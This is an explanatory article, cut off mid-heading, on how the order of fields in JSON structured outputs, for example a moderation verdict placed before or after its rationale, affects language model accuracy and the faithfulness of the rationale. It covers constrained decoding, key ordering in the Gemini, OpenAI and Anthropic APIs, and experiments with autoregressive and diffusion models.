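# How field order in structured outputs affects the decisions and judgments of language models

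## What is a structured output, and why might the order of its fields matter?

A structured output is an answer that a language model gives as named fields in a fixed format, usually the plain-text notation JSON. Developers ask for answers in this form when software has to act on them. In a moderation system, for example, software reads a label from one field, and the people who run the system usually want written reasons, called the rationale, in another field so that they can check the label later.

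Suppose a chatbot user asks which sleeping tablets dissolve in juice without a taste, and adds that a flatmate has trouble sleeping. A moderation model could return this:

```json
{
  "verdict": "unsafe",
  "rationale": "A tasteless dose in juice suggests the flatmate would not know about it."
}
```

or this:

```json
{
  "rationale": "A tasteless dose in juice suggests the flatmate would not know about it.",
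  "verdict": "unsafe"
}
```

A program that looks up fields by name treats the two objects as the same, but the model produced them differently. In the verdict-first order, it wrote "unsafe" before any of the rationale, then wrote a rationale to go with that verdict. In the reasons-first order, it had already written the rationale when it reached the verdict. Real systems use the verdict-first layout. Groq's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, a documentation page from a company that hosts models, shows a detector for attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. The detector outputs the violation, category and rationale fields in that order.

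### How a model fills in the fields

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. According to *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025), the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the system draws the next token from them. The system then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Such a model is called autoregressive because each token depends on everything before it. The model never goes back to change a token, so an answer placed before its reasoning is fixed before the reasoning is written. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "premature commitment".

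The developer specifies the fields in a schema, which lists their names and types and often their order. Constrained decoding enforces the schema by blocking, at each step, every token that would break it. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how this works for JSON. The system converts the schema into a grammar and, after every token, works out which tokens could legally come next. With a schema that has a single numeric field named "value", an opening brace is legal at the very start, but not once the model has written the first letters of the field's name. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, gives the rule as a formula. If p(w) is the model's own probability for token w at some step, constrained decoding draws instead from

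q(w) = p(w) / Z if the schema allows w, and q(w) = 0 otherwise,

where Z is the sum of p over all the allowed tokens.

Suppose the verdict field above allows only "safe" and "unsafe", and each is a single token. The model might assign a probability of 0.27 to "unsafe", 0.33 to "safe" and 0.40 to other continuations, such as the opening words of a discussion of the case. The mask removes the 0.40, and dividing the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.60, gives 0.45 for "unsafe" and 0.55 for "safe". The output is now certain to contain an allowed label, but the model can no longer start by weighing the case, even if it was likely to.

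On OpenAI's own test of how reliably models follow complex schemas, an older GPT-4 model without the feature scored under 40%, and the new model with it scored 100%. These scores measure only the form of the output. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that such guarantees limit what the decoder can emit but do not change the model's preferences or the correctness of the content.

Field names are also part of the text that later fields depend on. Le replaced a neutral field name, "steps", with an instruction to solve the problem step by step, and changed nothing else. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, one small open model (Qwen2.5-7B) rose from 81% to 89% correct, while another (Llama-3.2-3B) fell from 61% to 48%. An order swap, an experiment that changes only the order of the fields and compares the decisions, therefore changes both whether the verdict comes after a rationale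 and which field names it comes after.

### Judges, tool calls and reasoning models

Moderation is one of several uses where one schema holds both a decision and its reasons. Another is the LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other outputs, where the score takes the place of the moderation verdict. In *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), for instance, GPT-4o reads another model's reasoning and assigns a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the text supports a claim.

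A tool call, or function call, is a structured output that names a function and its arguments for software to run, such as a database query or a flight search. The model's decision is which function to call and with what arguments. Some APIs let a developer force the model to make a tool call. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, recommends tool calls for connecting a model to other systems and structured replies for answering the user. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes the same grammar-based constraints for replies and tool calls, and the question of field order arises for both.

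Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. A schema can include it as a field. In OpenAI's 2024 announcement, the schema for the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger puts a list of reasoning steps before the answer.

Reasoning models are trained to produce reasoning before the visible output, so even an object that puts the verdict first can follow a good deal of reasoning. In Groq's example, the violation label opens the JSON, but OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes the underlying model as writing a chain of thought and then a policy decision. A reader who saw only the JSON would miss that reasoning. An effect of field order in a model that doesn't reason first may therefore shrink or vanish in one that does.

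### Two routes to one verdict

Here x stands for everything the model has read before it answers, v for the verdict and r for the rationale. In the verdict-first order, the model draws v from p(v|x), the probability of each verdict given x alone, and then draws r from p(r|x,v). In the reasons-first order, it draws r from p(r|x), and then v from p(v|x,r).

If all four of these quantities came from one consistent joint distribution over verdicts and rationales, the order would make no difference to how often each verdict appears. The chain rule of probability gives

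p(v|x) · p(r|x,v) = p(v,r|x) = p(r|x) · p(v|x,r),

and adding up over all possible rationales gives

p(v|x) = Σ p(r|x) · p(v|x,r).

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove the general result that the probability of a whole sequence is the same whatever order one uses to break it into conditional probabilities.

Here is the moderation case with numbers. Let there be just two possible rationales. Rationale r1 points out that the flatmate would not know about the dose; the model writes it 60% of the time, and it leads to "unsafe" 90% of the time. Rationale r2 treats the message as an ordinary question about sleep; the model writes it 40% of the time, and it leads to "unsafe" only 20% of the time. Reasons-first then gives "unsafe" with probability

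0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

A consistent model would output "unsafe" 62% of the time whether the reasons or the verdict came first. But the masked verdict field above, where the verdict comes first, gave 45%. A system that acts on the likelier label would block the message if the reasons came first and allow it if the verdict did, even though the model and message are the same.

Two caveats apply to interpreting such a gap. First, the equality holds for frequencies under random sampling. Many systems instead take the most likely token at every step, and then even a perfectly consistent model can give different verdicts under the two orders. Suppose three rationales have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and lead to "unsafe" 90%, 10% and 10% of the time. The overall probability of "unsafe" is 42%, so a model that always takes the most likely option writes "safe" when the verdict comes first.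 When the reasons come first, it writes the first rationale and then "unsafe". Second, x itself changes slightly if the prompt contains the schema, because the schema lists the fields in a different order.

### Why the direct route might be worse

The usual explanation for a gap is that the model computes p(v|x) less well when it has no intermediate text to work from. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) offers a reason this would happen even though reasoning adds no new facts. Its example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Pages about countries name the capital and pages about cities describe the climate, but few pages connect a country to its capital's climate. A model that first writes "Paris" can join two associations it has seen often, instead of relying on one it has hardly seen.

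They proved a simple version of this for variables arranged in a chain, where the model has seen only neighbouring pairs in training. For two variables that never appeared together, a direct estimate is no better than a uniform guess, while working through the variables in between brings the estimate partway to the true value. They then trained language models on artificial data and found that intermediate steps helped only when the data came in overlapping local clusters. This suggests that in moderation, the rationale should help most when it takes a couple of inferences to see why a message is dangerous. It probably helps little with a crude threat that resembles thousands of labelled examples.

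Ordinary training does not force the two routes to agree. Luo and colleagues trained 27 small GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers, with the tokens in forward, backward or scrambled order. The forward and backward models came close to the equality that theory predicts, but the forward ones did consistently better, by a margin that grew with model size. The scrambled ones did much worse. Each model was trained on only one order, so the result is only indirect evidence about a single model that fills in a schema in two different orders. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) tested a single model that can fill in positions in any order. The probability it gave to the same text varied with the order by about half a nat per token, which is a factor of roughly 1.6 per token.

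The strongest current models look better on a related test. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models, in separate calls, for the probability of an event, the probabilities of the hidden facts behind it, and the event's probability given each of those facts. The direct answer should equal the weighted sum of the conditional probabilities. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the difference averaged under two percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro deviated more, and the deviations persisted after rewording. Where the two answers diverged most, Gemini's weighted sum was closer to the truth 64% of the time, whereas for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct answer had the smaller average error. Potash measured stated probabilities and let the models reason before every answer, so the test did not isolate the effect of field order. Its results do count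 against assuming that answering intermediate questions first always gives a better answer.

He and colleagues give another reason for caution. A consistent reasoner's average belief after reasoning equals its belief before. This is the summation formula again, with "before" and "after" in place of the two sides. They regressed the change in a model's expressed belief on its starting belief, across forecasting questions, contested value questions and reviews of academic papers. The change was widely predictable, and models tended to move further toward whatever they had leaned to at the start. If reasoning about the flatmate message went that way, an initial lean toward "safe" would tend to grow stronger, and the reasons-first order would never reach 62%.

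### What an early verdict does to the reasons

Go back to the consistent model, the one that says "unsafe" 62% of the time in either order, and suppose it has just written "safe" in a verdict-first schema. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the rationale treating the message as an ordinary sleep question comes next:

p(r2 | x, safe) = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.32 / 0.38 ≈ 0.84.

That rationale had a 40% chance before the model wrote its verdict. Once the model has written "safe", its chance is 84%, and the chance of the rationale that points out the danger has dropped from 60% to 16%. The model is now likely to write reasons that fit its verdict. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the same formula deliberately in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*. To help train a reasoning model, they show a second model the correct answer as a hint and train it to write thinking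 that is likely to lead to that answer.

Among a consistent model's reasons-first outputs that end in "safe", 84% also carry the sleep-question rationale, so nobody could tell from the finished outputs which order had produced them. The orders differ in which field depends on the other. If someone stopped a reasons-first model before its verdict and replaced the sleep-question rationale with the one about the unwitting flatmate, the chance of "unsafe" would rise from 20% to 90%. The same replacement after a verdict-first "safe" would not change the verdict, because the model has already written it. This effect is called lock-in.

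With an inconsistent model, the rationales shift as well. If the verdict-first model outputs "unsafe" only 45% of the time but still produces rationales for each verdict in the proportions above, the sleep-question rationale appears in about 52% of all outputs, up from 40%. A reviewer reading the logs would find more messages judged safe and more explanations of why they were harmless.

### Three separate claims about verdict-first schemas

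People who warn against putting the verdict first may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

One claim is that models are less accurate when they give the verdict before the reasoning. Testing this requires questions with known answers and a change in field order alone. Researchers must also separate the effect of order from the accuracy a model loses by having to follow any format at all, which *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) attributes to "premature serialization". The claim applies to models that write from left to right. Yu and colleagues also studied masked diffusion models, which start with every position blank and first fill in the ones they are most confident about. When the answer came at the top of the output, one such model settled on it after about 10 of 256 steps for simple sums and about 203 for the hardest, by which time it had usually filled in much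 of the reasoning below.

Another claim is that putting the verdict first shifts scores. A judge might give an average of 6 in one order and 7 in the other, and if no correct score exists, neither average is more accurate. The shift may also have no practical effect if every score moves by the same amount, since the ranking stays the same. When a system acts on a threshold, the effect depends on where that threshold is set. In the moderation example, a drop from 62% to 45% reverses the outcome for a system that blocks at 50% but not for one that blocks at 40%.

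The remaining claim is that putting the verdict first makes the rationale a poor record of the decision. This can be true even when accuracy and scores stay the same. The consistent model gives each verdict equally often in both orders, but when the verdict comes first, the written reasons did not help produce it. Reasons that support a decision they did not cause are called post-hoc rationalization. Putting the rationale first lets the reasons affect the verdict but does not guarantee that they do, since the verdict may already be fixed inside the model before it writes any text. Swapping the order and comparing only the verdicts therefore cannot settle this claim. A more direct test is to change the reasons and see whether the verdict changes.

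## Do APIs write the fields in the order the schema lists them?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now document that their models write fields in the order of the schema, though Anthropic makes an exception for optional fields. But the schema that reaches the model may not list the fields in the order the developer typed them. The JSON standard defines an object as an unordered collection of names and values. A JSON schema is a JSON object, so any program that handles it may sort or regroup its keys without breaking the standard.

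A schema usually passes through several programs. The developer writes a class in, say, Python, and a library converts it into a JSON schema. The provider's SDK, a code library for calling its API, turns the schema into text and sends it. The provider's server then compiles it into the grammar that constrained decoding enforces. If any of these steps reorders the fields, it changes what the model writes first. This usually produces no error, because the finished object still has the right fields and types.

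### How sorting turns reasons-first into verdict-first

Suppose a developer declares these properties:

```json
{
  "reasoning": {"type": "string"},
  "answer": {"type": "string", "enum": ["safe", "unsafe"]}
}
```

If one of the programs sorts the keys alphabetically, "answer" moves to the top. Once the model has written the opening brace and quotation mark, the grammar allows only "answer" as the field name. The mask blocks "reasoning" even if the model gives it a probability of 0.95. The model then has to choose "safe" or "unsafe" before it can write any reasoning. Prompting it to reason first doesn't help, because the mask sets the probability of "reasoning" to zero however much the prompt raises it.

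Whether alphabetical sorting puts the decision before the reasons depends on the field names. "Rationale" precedes "verdict" alphabetically, so sorting puts the rationale first whichever order the schema lists them in. But it would move "decision" ahead of "explanation" in a reasons-first schema. A developer could therefore test one schema, see nothing wrong, and run into the problem later after renaming a field.

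### Gemini's change of rule

Google's Gemini API used to sort this way by default. In *Gemini does not respect the order of the properties in a schema*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer wanted a rationale before a choice but found that the SDK ignored the declared order. The developer traced this to SDK code that stored the properties in a type of map that does not preserve order. In *Output order in structured outputs*, another developer streamed Gemini 1.5 Flash's output as it categorised presentation slides, and saw it fill in "primary_categories" before "reasoning". JT, in *Issue with Key Ordering in Controlled Generation on Gemini 1.5*, described a country code that appeared before the reasoning about the country. Castillo, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, found the same flaw in function calling, so it could affect tool calls too.

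These are individual reports, but they matched Google's documentation at the time, which yiling quotes in *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*: "By default, the API orders properties alphabetically". A Google staff member replied that Gemini kept the declared order when developers called it through its OpenAI-compatible interface. With the same schema, the model could therefore write its reasons before its verdict through one interface and after it through the other.

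Google also had a setting called propertyOrdering, which listed the field names in the desired order. Developers in *Generating the structured output in a specific order* and other threads reported that it worked in Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, but not in AI Studio.

On 5 November 2025, the Gemini API began keeping the schema's key order by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, including through the OpenAI-compatible interface, according to Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025). Google's undated guide *Strukturierte Ausgaben*, which includes examples for Gemini 3.6 Flash, gives the same rule and adds that Gemini 2.0 models still need an explicit propertyOrdering list. For the newer Interactions API, Google lists the supported schema features but gives no rule on order.

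Preserving the order does not guarantee that the reasons come first. Google illustrates the new behaviour with a spam filter whose "decision" field can take two forms. The form for spam contains a reason and then the type of spam. The form for everything else contains a summary and then whether the content is safe for all audiences. If the decoder enforces both forms strictly, the model classifies the message as spam by writing the key "reason", before it gives any reason, because the two forms start with different keys. A single form with a shared explanation field, followed by the label, would avoid this.

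### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's undated guide, which uses GPT-5.6 in its examples, says that outputs follow the order of the keys in the schema. Every field must be required, so a developer who wants an optional field has to let its value be null. The model still writes that field in order.

Some users have reported exceptions. In *Key Ordering Issue in OpenAI Structured Outputs Despite Specified Sequence*, a developer got reordered keys even with strict mode on. Another thread, *Structured output JSON reorder in playground*, suggests one way this can happen. A user found that OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out prompts, sometimes rearranged the schema after a save or a small edit, and the model then followed the new order.

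Anthropic's guide, also undated, covers models up to Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. According to the guide, Claude writes required properties first and then optional ones, keeping schema order within each group. In the guide's example, the schema lists notes, name, email and age but requires only name and email, so Claude writes name, email, notes and age.

This rule matters for moderation, because a developer may well treat the verdict as essential and the rationale as a bonus. Here is such a schema in Pydantic, a Python library for declaring data formats as classes:

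```python
class Moderation(BaseModel):
    rationale: str = ""
    verdict: Literal["safe", "unsafe"]
```

The class lists the rationale first, but the empty string gives it a default value, so Pydantic leaves it off the schema's list of required fields. If Claude receives the schema unchanged, it writes the verdict first and may omit the rationale. Anthropic recommends marking every property as required, which here means deleting the default. Its Java SDK automatically marks every property as required when it derives a schema from a class.

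### Reordering in the developer's own code

Even a provider that follows the schema exactly can receive the fields in the wrong order. OpenAI's sample code for Go lists a schema's properties as title, authors, abstract and keywords, but stores them in a map. Go maps have no order, and Go's standard JSON encoder sorts their keys alphabetically, so with that encoder the server receives abstract, authors, keywords and title. If a developer copied this pattern for "reasoning" and "answer", the schema would reach the API with "answer" first, and the API promises to keep the order of the schema it receives.

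One of Anthropic's Java samples builds its properties with `Map.of`. Java doesn't specify the order of entries in such a map, and the order can change between runs of a program. The field order could therefore differ between two servers running the same code.

Class inheritance can also move a field. Suppose a team already has a class for bare decisions and extends it to include reasons:

```python
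class Decision(BaseModel):
    verdict: Literal["safe", "unsafe"]

class ExplainedDecision(Decision):
    rationale: str
```

Pydantic puts a parent class's fields before the child's. ExplainedDecision inherits the verdict and adds the rationale, so its schema lists the verdict first. Declaring the verdict again below the rationale doesn't move it, because the field keeps its position from the parent. To get the rationale first, the team would have to put it in a parent class whose fields come before the verdict, or write the combined class from scratch.

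Software between the developer and the provider can also interfere. Braintrust's *400 Error When Using proxyOrdering* describes a proxy that renamed Gemini's propertyOrdering setting. Google's server rejected the unknown name, so the developer saw an error. If the proxy had dropped the setting instead, the developer would have had no warning.

### Open-source engines and a model trained on one order

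Developers who run open models themselves often use vLLM, a program that serves models. It applies the same token-by-token masking as the commercial APIs (Red Hat, 2025), but relies on a separate engine, such as Outlines or XGrammar, to compile the schema. That engine determines whether the model must write the fields in the schema's order.

Predibase's *Structured Output (JSON)* describes how Outlines works in LoRAX, another program for serving models. Outlines converts the schema into a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, and then into a state machine that lists the valid tokens at each point. The simplest pattern for an object lists its fields in one fixed order. A pattern that spelled out every possible order would have to include 24 orders for four fields and more than 3.6 million for ten.

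If an engine doesn't enforce field order, the model can write the fields in any order. In *Does LMFE_STRICT_JSON_FIELD_ORDER not work?*, a vLLM user turned on a setting meant to enforce field order in the LM Format Enforcer engine, but the model still sometimes wrote its response before its reasoning. The user also sometimes got invalid JSON, so the problem may not have been limited to field order.

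Enforcing an order can cause trouble of its own if the model was trained on a different one. Rubrik's *LoRAX + Outlines* (2024), a post about Predibase's software, measured this. The team fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, to find names in text and sort them into four fields: person, organization, location and miscellaneous, in that order. Their first schema listed the fields alphabetically, and Outlines enforced that order. They compared three set-ups on about 3,500 test examples:

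| Set-up for the fine-tuned model | Score |
|---|---|
| Schema in the order learned in training | 0.804 |
| No schema | 0.710 |
| Schema in alphabetical order | 0.650 |

The score is multiset Jaccard similarity, which measures overlap rather than accuracy. It is 1 when the output contains exactly the right items and 0 when it contains none of them. The alphabetical schema scored lower than no schema. Rubrik's explanation is that the schema kept forcing the model to write field names to which it gave a low probability, which caused errors in the text that followed. Some outputs also produced hundreds of blank characters until they hit the length limit, so part of the drop comes from broken outputs rather than misplaced names.

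None of the four fields gives reasons for another, so the result isn't evidence that putting reasons first is better. It does suggest caution about changing the field order a model was fine-tuned on. A moderation model trained to write its label first might do worse if a schema forced it to start with a rationale, and retraining it on the new order would be safer.

### Renaming keys to control the order

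While Gemini sorted fields alphabetically, developers renamed them to get the order they wanted. In *Output order in structured outputs*, changing "reasoning" to "explanation" was enough to put it before "primary_categories". Another participant suggested prefixes, as in "a_reasoning" and "b_primary_categories". A new name works only if it comes before the other field's name alphabetically, so "explanation" would still come after "answer", but "analysis" would come before it.

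The side effect is that the model reads the new name too. In Le's study, rewording a single key raised one model's maths score and lowered another's. The study tested seven open models on GSM8K and on Math500, a harder set of maths problems, using vLLM and XGrammar. The output always had a reasoning field and an answer field in a fixed order. Le replaced the neutral name "steps" with a sentence in the enforced schema, in the copy of the schema shown in the prompt, in both or in neither.

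When the sentence appeared only in the enforced schema, five models improved on GSM8K and two got worse, with changes from −12 to +8 percentage points. On Math500, only two of the seven changes were statistically clear, and both were losses, one of 18 points. A version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model gained 6 points on GSM8K when it always took the most likely token but lost 13 when it sampled at random.

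Part of the harm may come from a mismatch between the prompt and the schema. Llama-3.2-3B lost 12 points on GSM8K when only the enforced schema had the new name. With the new name in both the prompt and the schema, it scored 68.5%, 8 points more than with the neutral name. Six of the seven models did better on GSM8K with the new name in both places than in neither. A developer who renames a key should therefore change it in the prompt as well.

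Le's sentence is a much bigger change than an "a_" prefix. The study did not test prefixes or the large commercial models, so it gives no estimate of how "a_reasoning" would affect Gemini. It does show that renaming keys to swap their order changes both the names and the order, and either could cause a difference in the verdicts. Setting the order directly avoids this. Renaming can also conflict with a provider's rules. Anthropic warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may make Claude refuse, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

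## Does writing the answer first make it less accurate?

Writing the answer first can make it much less accurate when the answer takes several steps to work out and the model does no reasoning before its visible output. On one set of arithmetic problems, a small open model got 92% right when it wrote its reasoning first and 29% when it wrote the answer first. On tasks that require a single label, the differences are mostly small, and some models did better when they gave the label first.

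These results come from order swaps, where both versions contain the same fields. Many published studies instead compare a schema that has a reasoning field with one that doesn't. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) reports that adding a reasoning field before the label raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores by 14.6 and 17.5 points. In *PRISM-Bench* (2025), a set of visual puzzles, reasoning before the answer raised one model's score by almost 9 points and lowered another's by about 4. Neither comparison shows what effect the same reasoning would have had after the answer.

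### From worked examples to JSON fields

Wei and colleagues tested an early version of the swap in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that made chain of thought widely known. They put a few worked examples in the prompt for the model to imitate, and in one variant each example gave its answer before its reasoning. When models wrote the answer first, they did about as well on school maths problems as they did with examples that contained no reasoning, and they improved only when they wrote the reasoning first.

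In *Structured outputs: don't put the cart before the horse* (2024), Castillo tested GPT-4o with a JSON "reasoning" field placed before or after the "answer" field. Castillo gave the model reasoning puzzles from the LiveBench benchmark, such as how many pieces result from two parallel cuts through a triangle, and ran each order three times. GPT-4o got 46.7% right with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first. Castillo doesn't state the number of puzzles, but every published percentage is a multiple of 1/150, which would fit 50 puzzles asked three times. The gap would then be 20 answers out of 150.

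The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 35.3% to 58.0% for reasons-first and 22.7% to 44.7% for answer-first, yet a paired test gave a p-value below 0.01. The intervals are wide mainly because some puzzles are much harder than others in either order. The paired test removes that variation by comparing each puzzle's score in one order with its score in the other. The test was one-sided, so it tested only for an advantage to reasons-first.

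The scoring may have widened the gap. Castillo's code accepted an answer only if the field matched the expected text exactly, apart from asterisks, and the triangle puzzle includes an instruction to think step by step. When the answer field comes first, a model can write out its reasoning before answering only in that field. A model that did this would score zero even if it reached the right number.

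Castillo gave GPT-4o the schema in the prompt and turned on OpenAI's JSON mode, which makes the output valid JSON but doesn't enforce field names or their order. The code rejected any finished output with the keys in the wrong order and allowed three attempts in all.

### Models that can postpone the answer

Castillo's result fits the lock-in explanation but doesn't test it, because GPT-4o always writes from left to right. Answer-first outputs might be less accurate for other reasons. The layout may be rare in training data, or the prompt for it may be confusing. Yu and colleagues separated these possibilities by including masked diffusion models, which can leave the answer blank at the top and fill it in later.

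The study compared three models of similar size. Qwen2.5-7B is an autoregressive model, LLaDA-8B is a diffusion model trained from scratch, and Dream-7B is a diffusion model initialized from the weights of an autoregressive one. All three answered GSM8K, Math500 and a new set of 1,000 problems called ReasonOrderQA, writing their responses under plain-text headings instead of in JSON fields.

Each ReasonOrderQA problem contains a few numbers, given in sentences like "The secret key X is 7", scattered through about a thousand tokens of filler. The model has to find the numbers and use them to calculate the value of a formula. The formulas have four levels of difficulty, from X + Y + Z to (X − Y × Z) × W. In the reasons-first order, the model lists the numbers it found, explains the calculation and then gives the answer. In the answer-first order, it gives the same three parts in reverse.

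If answer-first did badly because of the layout or the prompt, LLaDA should suffer about as much as Qwen. If the trouble is that the model must settle the answer before the steps exist, LLaDA should suffer less. On GSM8K, LLaDA got about 55% right in either order, with a relative difference of around 2%. Qwen managed only about 23% when it answered first. Over the three datasets, Yu and colleagues put Qwen's relative loss at between 22% and 67% and LLaDA's at no more than 14%, although their detailed results for ReasonOrderQA give slightly higher figures for both:

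| Model and filling rule | Reasons first | Answer first | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, left to right | 91.8% | 29.4% | 68% |
| LLaDA, strictly left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 26% |
| LLaDA, most confident positions first | 69.0% | 57.3% | 17% |
| LLaDA, random positions | 60.1% | 51.1% | 15% |

Dream lost 46% on GSM8K, 11% on Math500 and 16% on ReasonOrderQA. Yu and colleagues place it between the other two models and suggest that it kept some sensitivity to order from the autoregressive model it was built from. Dream clearly falls between the two on GSM8K, but on ReasonOrderQA its loss was about the same as LLaDA's.

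The rows for LLaDA are the better test of lock-in, because Qwen and LLaDA differ in much more than writing order. With the same weights and prompts, forcing LLaDA to fill positions from left to right raised its accuracy loss from 11.7 points to 16.8. Losing the option to postpone the answer therefore accounts for only about 5 points here, and most of the gap between LLaDA and Qwen must have other causes. One is that LLaDA, even when it fills positions from left to right, computes a guess for every blank position at every step, including the reasoning below the answer. Another is that Qwen's accuracy had further to fall, since it reached 92% with written reasoning.

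Random filling does surprisingly well in the table. It doesn't account for token difficulty, but on average it fills any given position about halfway through generation. Much of LLaDA's advantage may come simply from delaying the answer.

LLaDA's usual rule is to fill the positions where its confidence is highest first, which helps only when its confidence in the answer is low. For X + Y − Z, LLaDA fixed its answer after about 13 of 256 steps, nearly as early as for the easiest sums, and its accuracy then stayed at around 55%. For (X + Y) × Z, it fixed its answer after about 63 steps, and its accuracy kept rising after it had found the hidden numbers. A diffusion model can therefore also commit to an answer too early if a problem looks easier than it is.

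When Qwen wrote its reasons first, it beat every version of LLaDA by at least 17 points, so LLaDA is still not the better choice for a developer who can edit the schema.

### When the last field gets its answer first

Diffusion models also allow the reverse experiment, in which the answer comes last in the text but the model fills it in early. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) studied LLaDA-8B, Dream-7B and LLaDA-1.5, a version of LLaDA with further preference training.

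One experiment used 640 GSM8K questions rewritten as multiple-choice problems with four options. The output had a fixed layout, with a "Reasoning:" heading, 280 blank positions, a "Final answer:" heading and one blank position for a letter from A to D. Although the reasoning came first in this layout, LLaDA-8B typically chose its letter within the first 2% of the generation steps, and Dream within the first 1%, when they had written almost none of the reasoning.

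Yeom and colleagues then blocked the answer position until step 140, about halfway through the process. Any interference might change accuracy, so as a control they instead blocked a reasoning token that the model would have filled in at almost the same moment as the answer, chosen separately for each question.

| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
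| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer beat the control by 2.5, 2.2 and 13.9 points. For Dream, the delay corrected 18.0% of the answers and made 3.6% wrong. The questions, layout and prompt stayed the same, so this is good evidence that settling the answer early causes errors. The size of the effect is harder to generalize. Dream did unusually badly on this task even without the delay, which Yeom and colleagues could not explain. The reserved slot also seems to encourage an early answer, since without it Dream usually wrote its answer after the reasoning on competition maths problems.

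They also tested ordinary free-form output on 1,069 GSM8K questions. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt lowered LLaDA-8B's accuracy from 76.9% to 74.3%. It also raised the share of responses in which the model settled the answer before most of the reasoning, from 15.9% to 24.5%. When they allowed the model to fill only positions near the leftmost blank, accuracy rose to 82.5% without the added sentence and 83.2% with it. Without the added sentence, this restriction corrected 59.5% of the errors in responses that had settled the answer early and 16.4% of the other errors. The two groups of questions may differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the delay experiment.

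On MATH-500, the competition problems that Yu and colleagues also used, the restriction helped more when the model had fewer positions to fill. With 256 positions, LLaDA-8B wrote 80% of its reasoning after the answer, and the restriction raised accuracy by 9.3 points. With 1,024 positions, it wrote only 2% afterwards, and the gain was 0.4 points. The restriction made no measurable difference on two sets of programming tasks, where the answer is the whole function and has no separate slot. Yeom and colleagues conclude that their data do not support a general rule that later answers are better.

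The two diffusion studies describe LLaDA differently, but their numbers are similar. Yu and colleagues emphasise that it puts off hard answers even when they come first in the output, while Yeom and colleagues find that it often settles them early even when they come last. In Yu and colleagues' Math500 runs, LLaDA settled the answers to the harder problems after about 70 of 256 steps, or 27% of the way through. The figure in Yeom and colleagues' runs with 512 positions was 23%. LLaDA settles answers later than a left-to-right model would in the answer-first layout, but often before it has finished its reasoning.

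### Labels that hardly moved

The experiments so far used maths and logic puzzles. The results look different when the model has to assign a label, as it does in moderation and many other practical uses.

*FEANEL* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 1,000 essays by school pupils learning English, with more than 8,600 errors that teachers had marked and explained. The model receives one error with its correction and has to give a severity from 1 to 5, one of 29 error types and an explanation for the pupil. The explanation comes last by default, but Ye and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with the explanation first.

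| Essays and prompt | Type correct, explanation last | Type correct, explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary, short prompt | 61.7% | 62.0% |
| Secondary, short prompt | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Elementary, detailed prompt with an example | 66.6% | 65.9% |
| Secondary, detailed prompt with an example | 72.0% | 72.6% |

All the differences are smaller than one percentage point. The elementary set has about 3,000 errors, so sampling alone gives each of its percentages a standard error of roughly 0.9 points. The largest change was in severity on elementary essays with the detailed prompt, where the average distance from the teachers' rating fell from 0.78 to 0.70 when GPT-4o explained first. Ye and colleagues describe models as sensitive to the order of these sub-tasks, but such small differences give that description only weak support.

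Aleksiev, in *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?*, an undated blog post, asked four OpenAI models to name the style of a painting. The post expects reasoning models to show little effect of field order and suggests that other models might do better with the reasoning first. None of the four is a reasoning model, and there was still almost no difference:

| Model | Style, answer first | Style, reasons first | Two-step task, answer first | Two-step task, reasons first |
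|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.3% | 50.4% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.6% | 45.2% | 3.9% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 51.0% | 7.0% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.1% | 42.1% | 6.1% | 7.9% |

The two-step task was meant to need more reasoning. The model had to find the number of the painting's style in a list, add two, and choose the string with that many letters from a list of random strings. Only GPT-4.1 mini clearly did better with its reasons first. There are no error bars, and the scores are too low to show much. The models named the right style about half the time, so they would have scored about 50% if they could reliably choose the matching string, which they evidently could not do in either order.

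### GPT-4 labelled better before quoting its evidence

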